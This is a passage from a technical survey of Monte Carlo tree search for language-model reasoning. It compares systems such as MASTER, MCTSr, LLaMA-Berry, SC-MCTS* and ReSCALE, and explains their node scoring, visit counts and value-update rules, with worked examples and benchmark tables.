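Keeping three partial solutions took less time than keeping one, apparently because the solutions had fewer steps. MCTS scored 1.2 points higher than the simplest beam search but took more than three times as long. It scored 2.3 points lower than the beam search that kept three partial solutions, though slightly higher on OCWCourses, a harder set of university science problems. The comparison is inexact because beam search used a higher sampling temperature and so probably had more varied steps to choose from. Still, in this test, where a value model could score each step directly, most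 of the gain came from choosing among several candidates, and the repeated visits added little. Training helped more than either choosing among candidates or repeating visits, raising greedy accuracy on MATH from 33.2%, with two worked examples in the prompt, to 53.6%.

### Searching without simulation

Leaving out simulation is a bigger change in a step tree than in a complete-answer tree, which never needs a rollout. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *MASTER*, give two reasons for leaving it out. First, a rollout in question answering has no objective result, because the search cannot check the rollout's final answer. They criticise LATS for using the correct answer to score its attempts and to decide when to stop. Second, they argue that a reliable estimate usually takes more than 30 simulations, so RAP's single simulation is unlikely to give an accurate value. Thirty is only a rule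 of thumb, since far fewer simulations can distinguish a step whose rollouts succeed 90% of the time from one whose rollouts succeed 10% of the time, but the table of rollouts above supports their concern about using just one.

MASTER spends the saved tokens on a more careful evaluation of each step. Gan and colleagues call each node an agent. It writes a thought, takes an action such as a search or a click, and records the result. The language model then checks the facts in that step, and only after that gives a score for progress and a confidence in the score. If an agent proposes a final answer, the model judges whether it is correct. The search stops at the first answer that passes. An answer that fails sends its low score up the tree, and this is the only time that backpropagation happens. The value of a node is

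$$Q = c_0 r_0 + (1-c_0)\,\bar r$$

where r₀ is its first score, c₀ is the model's confidence in that score, and r̄ is the average score of the failed answers below it. A node with a first score of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.7 drops to 0.62 after a failed answer with a score of 0.2. If the confidence were 1, the value would stay at 0.8 however many answers failed, so the system can't correct a score that the model is sure about.

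In one of Gan and colleagues' examples, the question is which American comedienne and television host appeared in an interview series by Dawn French. On one branch, the model looked up Whoopi Goldberg and proposed her twice, but rejected both answers because the retrieved passage did not describe her as a television host. On another branch, it had found a passage that described Joan Rivers as a television host, and it accepted her name. The search recovered without any simulation, but it depended entirely on the model's checks against the retrieved text.

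Gan and colleagues tested MASTER with GPT-4 on 100 tasks from each of three benchmarks and averaged three runs.

| Method | HotpotQA (questions that combine facts) | WebShop (simulated shopping) | MBPP (short programs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no tree | 42.0% | 32.0% | 71.0% |
| LATS | 71.0% | 38.0% | 81.1% |
| Best specialised system | 73.3% | 70.2% | 91.8% |
| MASTER | 76.0% | 80.0% | 91.0% |
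| MASTER, one child per node | 73.3% | 79.7% | 90.3% |
| MASTER, no fact check | 62.3% | 56.3% | 86.3% |
| MASTER, random first scores | 23.3% | 15.7% | 74.3% |

On HotpotQA, MASTER used 10,937 tokens per question and LATS used 185,392. Some of that gap comes from the settings, since MASTER could expand only three nodes and add two children each time, while LATS had a much larger limit. With 100 questions, chance could explain a lead of three or five points on HotpotQA, but the gap on WebShop is too large to be explained that way.

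The last three rows show where the gains come from. With one child per node, MASTER can't branch and follows a single line of checked steps, yet it loses less than three points on every benchmark. Without the fact check, it loses almost 14 points on HotpotQA and almost 24 on WebShop, so the checking matters far more than the tree. Gan and colleagues did not test MASTER with rollouts, so their results show that a system can do well without simulation, but not that removing it helped. They also warn that smaller open models may not score their own progress well enough for this method.

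### Whether it is still Monte Carlo search

Monte Carlo methods estimate a quantity by averaging random samples, which in the 2006 search were the playouts. On a strict view, a search without playouts is not a Monte Carlo method. Gan and colleagues call simulation the core procedure of MCTS, but they still describe MASTER as MCTS adapted to language models. MASTER works more like best-first search, which keeps expanding whichever node currently looks best and revises its estimates when an answer fails.

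Common usage is looser. AlphaZero has no rollouts, but *Improving AlphaZero Using Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (Czech, Korus and Kersting, 2021) describes its search as Monte Carlo tree search, and Brunskill (2026) teaches it under that heading in *Lecture 14* of a Stanford course. On this view, the name covers all methods that grow a tree selectively, keep visit counts and average the estimates from the nodes below. Searching over text gives this view some extra support, because the language model samples candidate steps at random even without rollouts. But that randomness determines which steps enter the tree, and a scorer still has to estimate their value.

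Kocsis and Szepesvári's proof is about averages of sampled rewards, which approach the true value as samples accumulate. If a value model or the language model's own rating supplies the rewards instead, more iterations bring the averages closer to that scorer's estimates, and searching longer does not remove the scorer's errors.

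## Self-evaluation and other ways of scoring a node

The scorer limits what a longer search can achieve. The simplest scorer is the language model that wrote the text, since using it requires no additional training data or second model.

### Scores from the model's own probabilities

RAP takes three scores from its language model, and Hao and colleagues combine them differently for each task. Likelihood is the log probability the model assigns to an action. Agreement is the fraction of answers that match the most common one when the model answers the same sub-question several times. Self-evaluation is the probability that the model's next word is "Yes" when the program asks it "Is this reasoning step correct?"

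In the pens problem, suppose the model follows "40/12 = 3.33" with "3.33 × 9" in 90% of samples and rounds up in 10%. The likelihood scores are −0.11 for the mistake and −2.30 for the correct step, so the mistake scores higher because the model makes it more often. Agreement has the same weakness. If seven of ten samples say that Mara must buy 3.33 packs, that wrong answer scores 0.7. Self-evaluation makes the model read a finished step and judge it, so it is more likely to contradict what the model tends to write.

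For maths problems, RAP combines a self-evaluation score r₁, which here measures whether a sub-question is useful, with the agreement r₂:

$$r = r_1^{\alpha}\; r_2^{\,1-\alpha}$$

The weight α sets the balance between the two scores. The formula is a geometric mean, so one low score pulls the result down sharply. With α = 0.5, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 combine to 0.3, while an ordinary average would give 0.5.

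Hao and colleagues also tested the scores separately on Blocksworld, where RAP can count how many of the goal's conditions the blocks already meet.

| Scores used | Blocksworld problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Self-evaluation | 14% |
| Goal conditions met | 21% |
| Likelihood | 46% |
| Likelihood and goal conditions | 88% |
| All three | 91% |

In Blocksworld, self-evaluation was the weakest score on its own and added three percentage points when combined with the other two. It helped more on the first 300 problems of GSM8K, but only when the search was short. With one iteration, adding self-evaluation to agreement raised accuracy from 35.0% to 41.0%. With ten iterations, it raised accuracy from 44.7% to 45.0%, a difference of one problem. Adding likelihood instead lowered the ten-iteration accuracy to 42.3%, although likelihood was the most useful single score in Blocksworld.

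### Grades from −100 to 100

MCTSr asks the model to grade each answer from −100 to 100. Zhang and colleagues found that the model tended to give every answer a similar grade, so the grades did little to help the search choose between answers. They therefore told the model to grade as strictly as possible and deducted a fixed amount from any grade above 95. This can reverse the ranking of two answers. With a 10-point deduction, for example, an answer graded 97 drops to 87 and ranks below one graded 92.

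The model grades an answer again each time the search visits it, and grades the parent again whenever it grades a child. The answer's own value, before the search takes account of its rewrites, is the average of its lowest grade and its mean grade:

$$Q = \tfrac12\left(\min R + \bar R\right)$$

Here R is the set of grades and R̄ is their mean. Grades of 80, 60 and 40 have a mean of 60 and a minimum of 40, so Q is 50. Three grades of 55 give a Q of 55, so the answer with more consistent grades scores higher despite its lower mean.

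If an answer's grades vary, the rule also lowers its value as the search grades it again, because more grades make a very low one more likely. If grades are spread evenly between 40 and 80, Q averages 60 after one grade, 55 after three and 52 after nine. Together with the exploration bonus, this pushes the search towards answers it has graded less often.

Repeated grading reduces random variation but can't correct a mistake the grader makes every time. A tidy but wrong solution that prices the pens individually and ends at $30 may get 85 every time. Its value is then 85, higher than the 77.5 this formula gives a correct answer with grades of 95, 90 and 70.

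### Ranking answers by pairwise comparison

LLaMA-Berry compares solutions in pairs instead of grading them. A separate two-billion-parameter model, Gemma2-2B, reads a problem and two solutions and predicts whether the first is better. Zhang and colleagues trained it on about 7.8 million pairs. Some pairs came from solutions in which people had marked the quality of each step, and others contrasted correct and incorrect final answers. The idea is that "better than" means much the same thing across problems, while a grade of 70 may not.

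The program turns the comparisons into a ranking. Solution i beats solution j if the scorer gives it a probability of at least 0.5 of being better. If i beats j and j beats k, the program also counts i as beating k. It then ranks the solutions by how many others each one beats, and converts the rank into a score:

$$Q_g = 1-\frac{\text{rank}-1}{n-1}$$

where n is the number of solutions in the tree. Take three answers to the pens problem: A (3.33 packs, $30), B (4 packs, $36) and C (40 pens at $0.75, $30). Suppose the scorer prefers B to A with probability 0.9, B to C with 0.7 and C to A with 0.6. B has two wins, C has one and A has none, so their scores are 1, 0.5 and 0. A probability of 0.51 would have counted as much as 0.9. If a later rewrite beats all three, B drops to 0.67 and C to 0.33, although neither answer has changed.

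This scale always separates the answers, which MCTSr's grades often did not. But the best of three wrong answers still scores 1, so the score can't show whether the search has found an answer good enough to stop. Preferences can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which gives all three the same number of wins. The program breaks ties by comparing the probabilities for each pair, but those comparisons are then circular too.

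An answer's rank makes up 90% of its score, and the other 10% comes from comparing the answer with its own rewrites. Zhang and colleagues call the second part a win rate, but their formula counts the rewrites that beat the answer, which would reward an answer for being easy to improve.

### Comparing a large model with a small one

Gao, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Contrastive Monte Carlo Tree Search Reasoning*, describe SC-MCTS*, which scores a step by how differently a large model and a small one would have written it. The assumption is that the large model's strengths show where the two disagree. At each token of the step, the program compares the large model's probabilities P for the next token with the small model's probabilities S, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

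$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac12\sum_v P(v)\log_2\frac{P(v)}{M(v)} + \tfrac12\sum_v S(v)\log_2\frac{S(v)}{M(v)}$$

where M is the average of P and S, and the sums run over the tokens v that could come next. The result is 0 when the models agree completely and at most 1. If the large model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the small one gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.15. The contrastive score is the average over the step.

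The large model can be wrong when the two models disagree, and an easy step that both get right scores close to 0, so SC-MCTS* adds likelihood and self-evaluation scores. Gao and colleagues argue that earlier systems added up scores with very different ranges, so one score could outweigh the others. If likelihood scores vary by 5 and contrastive scores by 0.05, the contrastive score has almost no effect on a simple sum. SC-MCTS* subtracts each score's average and divides by its typical spread before adding the scores.

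When a score's values fall into separate clusters, the program standardizes each value using its own cluster's average and spread, which can reverse the order of the values. For example, if two clusters average 0.2 and 0.8, each with a spread of 0.05, a score of 0.25 becomes +1 and a score of 0.75 becomes −1.

Gao and colleagues started with random scores and added one component at a time. They used Llama-3.1-70B on Blocksworld problems that need six moves.

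| Scoring | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Random scores | 55.9% |
| Contrastive score | 62.5% |
| Likelihood added | 67.8% |
| Self-evaluation added | 70.4% |
| Scores put on a common scale | 73.7% |

Changes to selection and backpropagation raised the total to 80.9%. Self-evaluation again contributed least, though it was added last, which left it less room to improve the result. Tree search with random scores solved about 22 percentage points more than chain of thought, which solved 34.2% of the same problems. Better scoring added 18 points, a smaller gain, although Gao and colleagues conclude that the search's performance depends almost entirely on its scorer.

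Random scores probably did so much better here than no scores did in RAP because the model proposed the moves itself, from its own probabilities. In RAP's Blocksworld search, the program listed every legal move, and the model's knowledge entered only through the scores. Using Llama-3.1-70B and its own scoring, RAP solved 78.3% of the same six-move problems, so the full SC-MCTS* method improved on it by less than three percentage points.

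### Trained scorers, second models and code

A process reward model can score steps as the search writes them, and an outcome reward model can score finished answers. AlphaLLM uses both, along with a value model's prediction. Wei and colleagues give its formula as a weighted sum:

$$Q = \beta_1 V + \beta_2 R^{\text{PRM}} + \beta_3 R^{\text{ORM}}$$

where V is the value model's estimate, the two R terms are the process and outcome scores, and the β weights are settings. A step can then score well because it is sound in itself or because it tends to lead to a correct answer. Training such models takes many labelled examples, which are expensive for steps because someone has to judge each one.

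rStar checks answers with a second language model that has no special training for the job. The program gives this model the opening part of a solution and has it write the rest. If it reaches the same answer, the solution passes. Qi and colleagues used Phi3, a small model from Microsoft, as the checker for every model they tested, so Phi3 had to check its own solutions. The table compares a majority vote over the answers in the tree with selection that uses the check.

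| Model that wrote the solutions | GSM8K, vote | GSM8K, with check | GSM-Hard, vote | GSM-Hard, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 27.2% | 63.9% | 8.6% | 18.6% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 74.4% | 85.5% | 26.8% | 33.0% |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 88.7% | 91.1% | 33.4% | 37.5% |
| Phi3, checking itself | 90.4% | 90.7% | 46.6% | 46.6% |

The check helped every other model on both tests but barely helped Phi3. Phi3 had little room to improve on GSM8K, but on GSM-Hard it was wrong more than half the time and the check still added nothing. LLaMA2-7B's large gain comes partly from Phi3's greater ability, since Phi3 solves 83.5% of GSM8K with a single chain of thought that follows worked examples. This test therefore can't separate the benefit of a different checker from the benefit of a stronger one.

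Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *rStar-Math*, add a check that does not rely on a language model. Each step contains an explanation in words and Python code, and the program runs the code. They used these searches to produce verified solutions, then trained one small model to write steps and another to score them. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), they repeated this for four rounds, starting from 747,000 problems. A seven-billion-parameter model then reached 90.0% on MATH and 53.3% on AIME. Both models improved during training, so these figures do not show how much of the gain came from better scoring.

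Running the code catches steps that fail to execute, but a step based on a wrong idea often runs without error. The line `40/12*9`, for example, returns 30. Unit tests, which compare a program's output with the correct output for chosen inputs, would reject that line. They are the most reliable scorer in common use, but somebody has to write them, and a faulty program can still pass if the tests are incomplete.

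### Search with self-scores against a simple vote

LLaMA-Berry compared self-grading with its trained scorer using the same tree search. With eight iterations on GSM8K, the trained scorer raised the result from 82.0% to 95.0%. On AIME 2024, tree search with self-grading did no better than plain self-refine.

Zhang and colleagues also report results for majority voting, a simple alternative that they left out of that comparison. With a majority vote over eight answers per question, the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.8% on GSM8K. That is almost eight points more than the self-graded tree scored with eight iterations, each of which produced a critique as well as an answer. On AIME 2024, majority voting solved four problems and the self-graded tree solved two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

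The trained scorer's lead may come partly from how correct answers were counted. Zhang and colleagues measure the percentage of problems that have a solution meeting the grading criteria, which could include a correct answer anywhere in the tree. Another of their results suggests that they did count such answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, the model scored 30.4% alone and 92.4% with 16 iterations of LLaMA-Berry, well above the 78.0% of OpenAI's much stronger o1. A small scorer trained on maths would be unlikely to pick out the right science answer so reliably, but 16 random guesses among four options include the right one 99% of the time.

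This doubt does not apply to the majority-vote results, because the scorer does not choose the answer. On LLaMA-3-8B, LLaMA-Berry scored 86.4% on GSM8K with eight iterations, while a vote over eight ordinary samples scored 78.4%. On MATH500 the figures were 35.2% and 30.0%. The trained scorer therefore probably improves the search, but by less than the test of components suggests.

### How accurate the scorer has to be

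*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) varied the scorer's accuracy and measured the effect on three methods. CodeLlama-13B wrote SQL queries or Python programs to solve GSM8K problems. Re-ranking, another name for best-of-N, sampled five complete programs and kept the highest-scoring one. Iterative correction revised a program for up to ten rounds. Tree search built the program one line or SQL clause at a time, completed each partial program with rollouts, and gave each new step the best score among its completions.

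To control the scorer's accuracy, they simulated one that knew the correct result. It returned the true score s with probability τ and 1 − s otherwise, in which case a perfect program would score 0. Tree search did worse than both simpler methods when τ was 0.8 or less. At about 0.9, tree search's accuracy rose sharply and it began to beat them.

The threshold is this high partly because tree search relies on the scorer repeatedly, while re-ranking relies on it once. If a program has five lines and the search has to choose correctly at each one, a scorer that is right 80% of the time gets all five right 33% of the time, and one that is right 90% of the time gets all five right 59% of the time. Backtracking reduces this problem, but only if a later score reveals the mistake.

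Chen and colleagues then tested real scorers. Each scored pairs of programs for the same task, one correct and one incorrect, and the table gives the percentage of pairs in which the correct program scored higher. Guessing would give 50%. Spider and Bird are sets of questions about databases, and Bird is harder.

| Scorer | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% | 49.4% | 62.2% |
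| CodeLlama-13B, shown the result of running the program | 83.6% | 79.6% | 70.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.0% | 64.3% | 72.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, shown the result of running the program | 90.0% | 89.2% | 76.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.5% | 76.2% | 93.8% |

CodeLlama-13B did no better than chance at judging its own programs on Bird. In half of a sample of its mistakes, it had chosen a query that could not run. Rejecting such queries raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 78.8%. The same check raised its accuracy on GSM8K by only 2.3 points, probably because incorrect Python calculations seldom crash.

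With real scorers, tree search had no reliable advantage over re-ranking. GPT-3.5 Turbo, when given program results, was at about the 90% threshold on both database tests, but tree search and re-ranking performed about the same (66.0% and 67.0% on Spider, 22.7% and 22.3% on Bird). The simulation may have underestimated the threshold because its errors were random. A simulated scorer that overrated a faulty program would probably score the next version correctly, whereas a real scorer that misses a mistake is likely to miss it in every program that contains it.

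Even with the perfect scorer, tree search had only a modest lead on Spider (76.2% against 71.0%), since no scorer can select a program that the model never writes. On Bird, tree search with the perfect scorer solved 29.3% of problems and iterative correction 32.7%, though the difference was not statistically significant. In 12 of the 25 Bird problems that only iterative correction solved, tree search had picked the wrong step from several with equal scores. This can happen early in the search, when no rollout has yet found a correct program and every step scores 0.

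### Why search magnifies the scorer's mistakes

A larger search gives the scorer more chances to be wrong. Suppose it overrates one wrong step in ten. The chance that it overrates at least one is 34% among four wrong steps and 88% among twenty. The selection rule then sends the next iterations to the overrated step. The steps below it build on the mistake, and if the scorer overrates them too, the average at the top stays high. Re-ranking five answers can also pick an overrated one, but it doesn't generate more answers from it.

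Chen and colleagues found that when a wrong partial program got a high score, tree search committed to it and hardly explored anything else. Across the three tests, they examined 61 problems that re-ranking solved and tree search did not. The scorer had rated a wrong program above a correct one in 35 of them, and the search stopped before it found a correct program in the other 26.

Iterative correction showed the same weakness more clearly. When told to fix a Python program, CodeLlama-13B often just copied it and added an explanation in ordinary English. The explanation shared words with the problem, which raised the score the same model gave the result, but the result no longer ran. Accuracy on GSM8K fell to 10.2%, from 39.4% for a single greedy answer. Rejecting programs that did not run raised it to 42.2%.

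Wei and colleagues call the general pattern inverse scaling, in which a search with a poor scorer gets worse with more computation. Self-evaluation is especially prone to it because the same model produces the mistakes and scores them. A model that has learned to treat packs of pens as divisible will often write $30 and may also give it a high score.

### When checking is easier than solving

Hao and colleagues defend self-evaluation by arguing that recognising an error is sometimes easier than avoiding it. This is plausible for the pens problem, where a model can write 3.33 packs without considering that shops sell whole packs, then notice the error when it judges that line. It's also true of problems whose answers are quick to check, such as an equation that may take a page to solve but only one substitution to verify.

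Many competition problems have no such test. If the problem is to count the ways to colour a grid, and the proposed answer is 348, the checker has to count the colourings again or inspect every step of the argument. Either takes about as much skill as solving the problem. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which models without outside feedback rejected some of their own correct plans. They also cite a hypothesis that language models may be worse at judging text than at writing it.

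Their own figures fit the view that the task matters. For grade-school maths, GPT-4 Turbo picked the correct program in 93.8% of pairs, above the threshold at which tree search began to help. For database queries it was right about 76% of the time, because the scorer has to work out what a query would return from a database it can't see. Showing the weaker models the returned rows closed much of that gap.

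Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4 Turbo, and a current model would presumably pass the pairwise test on GSM8K easily, but it would also solve nearly all of GSM8K without a search. For search, a model needs to judge its answers well on problems that it usually gets wrong. Few of those answers are correct, so a larger share of the ones it accepts will be wrong. Suppose a scorer accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If half the answers in a tree are correct, 90% of those it accepts are correct. If only one in twenty is correct, only 32% of those it accepts are correct, and most of the nodes that the search goes on to develop are wrong.

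Wei and colleagues recommend tree search mainly where a reliable check of the final answer exists, as in programming and some mathematics. When scores are only weakly related to correctness, they prefer re-ranking or a vote over a few samples. They also suggest using roughly 20–30% of the computation for scoring, since a more careful scorer makes fewer mistakes but leaves less computation for the search.

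## Selecting branches, updating values and picking the final answer

Even with an accurate scorer, a search can spend most of its iterations on the wrong branches, or return a wrong answer when the tree also contains the right one.

### Visit counts and reworded steps

UCT gives a larger bonus to children with fewer visits because their value estimates are usually less certain. In text, however, a new child may just reword an old one, whose visits already provide a good deal of information about it.

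In *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, Zhang and colleagues give an example from a tree that a model produced for a maths problem:

```
Parent
├─ A: substitution, leads to a quadratic         8 visits
├─ B: the same substitution in other words       1 visit
└─ C: product identity and symmetric sums        1 visit
```

If the parent has 10 visits and c = 1, UCT's bonus is 0.54 for A and 1.52 for both B and C. The bonus therefore favors repeating the substitution under B as much as trying the new method under C. Each further rewording of A would also start with a large bonus. Zhang and colleagues call this count fragmentation.

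They also proved what it costs in the long run. Their measure is regret, the total reward a search loses by choosing anything other than the best option. Suppose every wrong approach appears in m different wordings. If each wording has its own visit count, the regret after T choices grows roughly as

$$2\ln T\sum_c \frac{m}{\Delta_c}$$

where the sum runs over the wrong approaches and Δ_c is the difference between the average reward of the best option and that of approach c. If all the wordings of an approach share one count, the m disappears. So m equivalent wordings multiply the leading cost of exploration by m. Zhang and colleagues proved the same result for a search tree, where the costs add up along the best path.

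The proof needs strong assumptions. All wordings of an approach must have exactly the same average reward, and in the tree version they must lead to identical subtrees with fixed rewards at the ends. There must be a single best option with only one wording, although a language model can usually phrase a good idea in as many ways as a bad one. The proof also assumes that the search with shared counts is given the groups of equivalent wordings in advance.

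The result also describes what happens as T goes to infinity. According to the same analysis, a search with separate counts eventually visits each wrong wording about 2 ln T/Δ² times. With a gap Δ of 0.5 and the 128 iterations that Zhang and colleagues allow per problem, that is about 39 visits per wording, so five wordings of one wrong approach would need more visits than the whole search has. The theorem supports the idea that rewordings waste effort, but it doesn't show how much a real search would save by sharing counts.

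#### A count learned from coin flips

LPC-MCTS keeps UCT's formula but replaces the visit count with an estimate of how familiar the reasoning is. The estimate comes from a small network attached to the language model. For each token the model writes during the search, the program pairs the model's internal state at that point with a new list of 20 random values, each +1 or −1, and trains the small network to predict the list from the state.

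Coin flips are unpredictable, so the network's best guess is the average of all the lists it has seen for that state. After one occurrence, every entry is +1 or −1, so its square is 1. After n occurrences, the average square is about 1/n, so the program can estimate the count by taking the reciprocal. Similar internal states lead to similar predictions, so visits to one wording should also raise the counts of wordings with similar internal states. To get one number for a node, the program averages the squares over the node's least familiar tokens, ignoring isolated ones, and takes the reciprocal.

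In one geometry problem, two children that continued the same algebraic expansion had learned counts of 11.77 and 12.45, while a child that used Stewart's theorem and an area argument had 8.46. The lower count gives the third child a larger bonus, but unfamiliar reasoning is not always better. In a question-answering example, two children that based their answer on retrieved evidence had counts of 9.01 and 9.54. A third, which pointed to a gap in the evidence and relied on the model's existing knowledge, had a count of 7.20, so the search would have favoured the child with the weakest support.

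The sharing is also weak. When Zhang and colleagues trained the small network 16 more times on one branch, counts rose by 5.5% for siblings with the same reasoning pattern and fell by 3.2% for siblings with a different one. A fully shared visit count of 10 would have risen to 26.

To measure the effect at answering time, they kept the trained language model fixed and changed only the count. Average accuracy over five maths competitions rose from 29.00% to 32.79% with Qwen2.5-7B and from 63.79% to 66.50% with Qwen3-4B. Accuracy here is the share of correct answers among the 16 that each tree produced, rather than the accuracy of one chosen answer. On questions answered by searching Wikipedia, the gains were only about half a point. Trees for those questions had an average of 1.82 distinct first steps, compared with 4.05 in maths, so there was less repetition to avoid.

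These gains may not come from the mechanism in the example with A, B and C. The small network no longer learns at answering time, so visiting a child doesn't change its count, and A's eight visits would not change B's. The bonus becomes a fixed preference for reasoning that was rare during training.

The learned counts also make the bonuses much smaller. Zhang and colleagues list a single exploration constant, c = 2. With ordinary visit counts, C's bonus in the first example is then about 2 higher than A's, as large as the full range of possible values, from −1 to +1. With the learned counts in the geometry example, the largest difference between bonuses is about 0.2. The search therefore follows the values much more closely with learned counts, and some of the gain may come from that. Testing ordinary visit counts with a smaller c would show how much.

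#### Merging nodes instead

FETCH, the system in *Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025), merges similar nodes instead of adjusting their counts. It groups new children that are close in meaning, using the same kind of numerical comparison as Huang and colleagues, so the search treats "3 + 4 = 7" and "4 + 3 = 7" as one node. When the search expands that node, it continues from the different wordings in turn, starting with the highest-scoring one, which keeps some variety in the next steps.

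The main risk is merging steps that look alike but aren't equivalent. Wang and colleagues found that a standard text-comparison model often missed differences in numbers, which would be a serious problem in maths. They retrained it on pairs of steps labelled either by a language model that judged whether the steps were equivalent, or by a program that checked whether swapping one for the other changed how likely a language model was to write the same continuations.

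Merging saved a lot of computation and had little effect on accuracy. On GSM8K, it cut MCTS from 10,700 to 3,030 tokens per problem, while accuracy went from 83.8% to 84.5%. On 500 problems from MATH, it cut tokens per problem from 59,000 to 20,300, while accuracy went from 37.4% to 38.0%. FETCH groups only children created in the same expansion, so the same idea can still appear in two distant parts of the tree.

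### When a larger search does worse

Besides repetition, selection can waste iterations in other ways. Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* that an AlphaZero-style search became less accurate with more computation. They followed the set-up of Feng and colleagues, in which a fine-tuned Llama2-7B writes one line per step and a value model scores partial solutions. The search uses PUCT. After a set number of iterations, it commits to a first step, mostly according to visit counts, and then searches again from there.

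Ugadiarov and colleagues examined trees that had led to wrong answers and found that a few steps had received most of the visits. The imbalance grew with a larger search budget, and the rule that favours the most visited step ignored alternatives that might have been better. Visit counts are reliable only if the search was well guided. If the value model overrates a step early on, the search keeps returning to it, and the rule then favours that step because of those visits.

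Their replacement, ReSCALE, uses a method called Sequential Halving for the step that the search is about to commit to. It divides the iterations into rounds, gives every remaining candidate the same number in each round, and drops the worse half at the end of the round. With 8 candidate steps and 24 iterations, the rounds are:

| Round | Candidates | Iterations for each | Iterations used |
|---|---|---|---|
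| 1 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The last two candidates have seven iterations each, so neither can win simply because the search visited it more often. The program compares candidates by the score

$$g + \ln p + (50 + N_{\max})\,v$$

where p is the model's probability for the step, v is the step's value, N_max is the highest visit count among the candidates, and g is a random number from the Gumbel distribution. The program starts with the candidates that have the highest g + ln p. This amounts to drawing different steps at random according to the model's probabilities, without drawing any step twice. Once values are available, they usually decide the result. With N_max = 7, a value advantage of 0.1 adds 5.7 to the score, while being ten times as probable adds only 2.3.

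Deeper in the tree, ReSCALE calculates a target share of visits for each child from its probability and value. It then visits the child whose actual share is furthest below its target.

The table shows the average accuracy over several settings of tree width, depth and number of iterations.

| Test | Tokens | AlphaZero-style search | ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, small budget | 500–2,000 | 56.0% | 55.1% |
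| GSM8K, medium budget | 6,000–8,000 | 56.7% | 57.9% |
| GSM8K, large budget | 16,000–18,000 | 53.6% | 58.4% |
| Game24, small budget | 200–2,000 | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Game24, medium budget | 2,000–4,000 | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Game24, large budget | 4,000–6,000 | 82.9% | 85.3% |

Best-of-32, which uses the same value model to pick from 32 separate answers, scored 53.4% on GSM8K with about 3,500 tokens and 54.1% on Game24 with about 2,500. At the large budget, the AlphaZero-style search was therefore no better on GSM8K than best-of-32, which used about a fifth of the tokens.

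In a separate test on GSM8K with 50 iterations, ReSCALE scored 60.1%. Replacing Sequential Halving with PUCT lowered the score by 4.7 points, and removing the Gumbel noise lowered it by 1.7 points, so most of the improvement came from how the search divided its iterations among the candidate steps.

ReSCALE stops accuracy from falling, but it has much less effect on the search's best result. On GSM8K, the best single setting of the AlphaZero-style search scored 58.8% at the small budget. ReSCALE's best setting scored 60.2% at the medium budget and 59.7% at the large one, so using several times as many tokens added about one point. On Game24, the AlphaZero-style search had the highest score, 86.7%, at the small budget. But results at that budget varied widely between settings, and choosing a setting after seeing its results overstates how well it performs.

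A drawback of Sequential Halving is that it discards candidates early, which Coulom avoided in Go. In the example, the program permanently drops four of the eight candidates after one iteration each. Halving also doesn't remove repetition. If six of the eight candidates were rewordings of one another, they would receive most of the first round's iterations.

### Updating values

Each new score changes the values of the nodes above it. The standard rule, which rStar uses, averages all the scores below a node. Another option is to take the maximum. RAP does this in maths problems, so a step gets the best average of any path through it.

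MCTSr's rule lies between the two. Zhang and colleagues average an answer's own value with that of its best rewrite:

$$Q' = \tfrac12\left(Q + \max_i Q_i\right)$$

If an answer has a value of 50 and its best rewrite has a value of 70, the answer's updated value is 60. Further rewrites that score below 70 don't change this. A descendant's influence halves at each level. For example, suppose an answer and its rewrite both have a value of 50, and a second rewrite, made from the first, has a value of 90. The first rewrite then rises to 70 and the original answer to 60.

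LLaMA-Berry moves the parent's value part of the way towards each new child:

$$Q \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,Q + \gamma\, Q_{\text{new}}$$

The setting γ, between 0 and 1, determines how far. The table applies the four rules to an answer with a value of 50 whose successive rewrites score 70, 40 and 20.

| Rule | After the rewrite worth 70 | After all three |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 60 | 45 |
| Maximum | 70 | 70 |
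| MCTSr | 60 | 60 |
| LLaMA-Berry, γ = 0.5 | 60 | 35 |

Three of the rules give the same value after one rewrite but different values after that. LLaMA-Berry's result also depends on the order of the rewrites, because recent scores count most. If the same rewrites had arrived in the opposite order, the final value would have been about 54. Giving recent scores more weight is hard to justify if the scores are fixed, since the order in which the model wrote the answers shouldn't matter. It makes more sense for LLaMA-Berry's own scores, which come from ranking all the answers in the tree and go out of date as new answers arrive.

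The best update rule depends on how accurate the scores are. Suppose five rewrites of an answer all have a true value of 50, and the scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the five scores will be about 62 on average, and with twenty rewrites it will be about 69, so taking the maximum favors answers with many rewrites. The average of the five scores will usually be within five points of 50. MCTSr's rule halves the overestimate from taking the maximum.

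With a reliable checker, the maximum is usually better than the average. Suppose programs that begin with step A pass 10%, 20% and 90% of their tests, while those that begin with step B all pass 50%. The average favours B, by 50% to 40%, but A has led to a nearly finished program. Because the search has no opponent, failures on other paths are mostly irrelevant.

Most scorers for maths are closer to the noisy case. Wang and colleagues sampled ten correct solutions to each problem and found that their scorer's ratings varied considerably, especially on harder problems. To reduce the noise before it entered the tree, they replaced part of the final result with the scorer's predictions for later steps during training, and averaged the ratings of several scorers when answering. This raised the accuracy of MCTS from 83.8% to 85.4% on GSM8K and from 37.4% to 39.4% on MATH, a larger gain than merging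 similar nodes gave.

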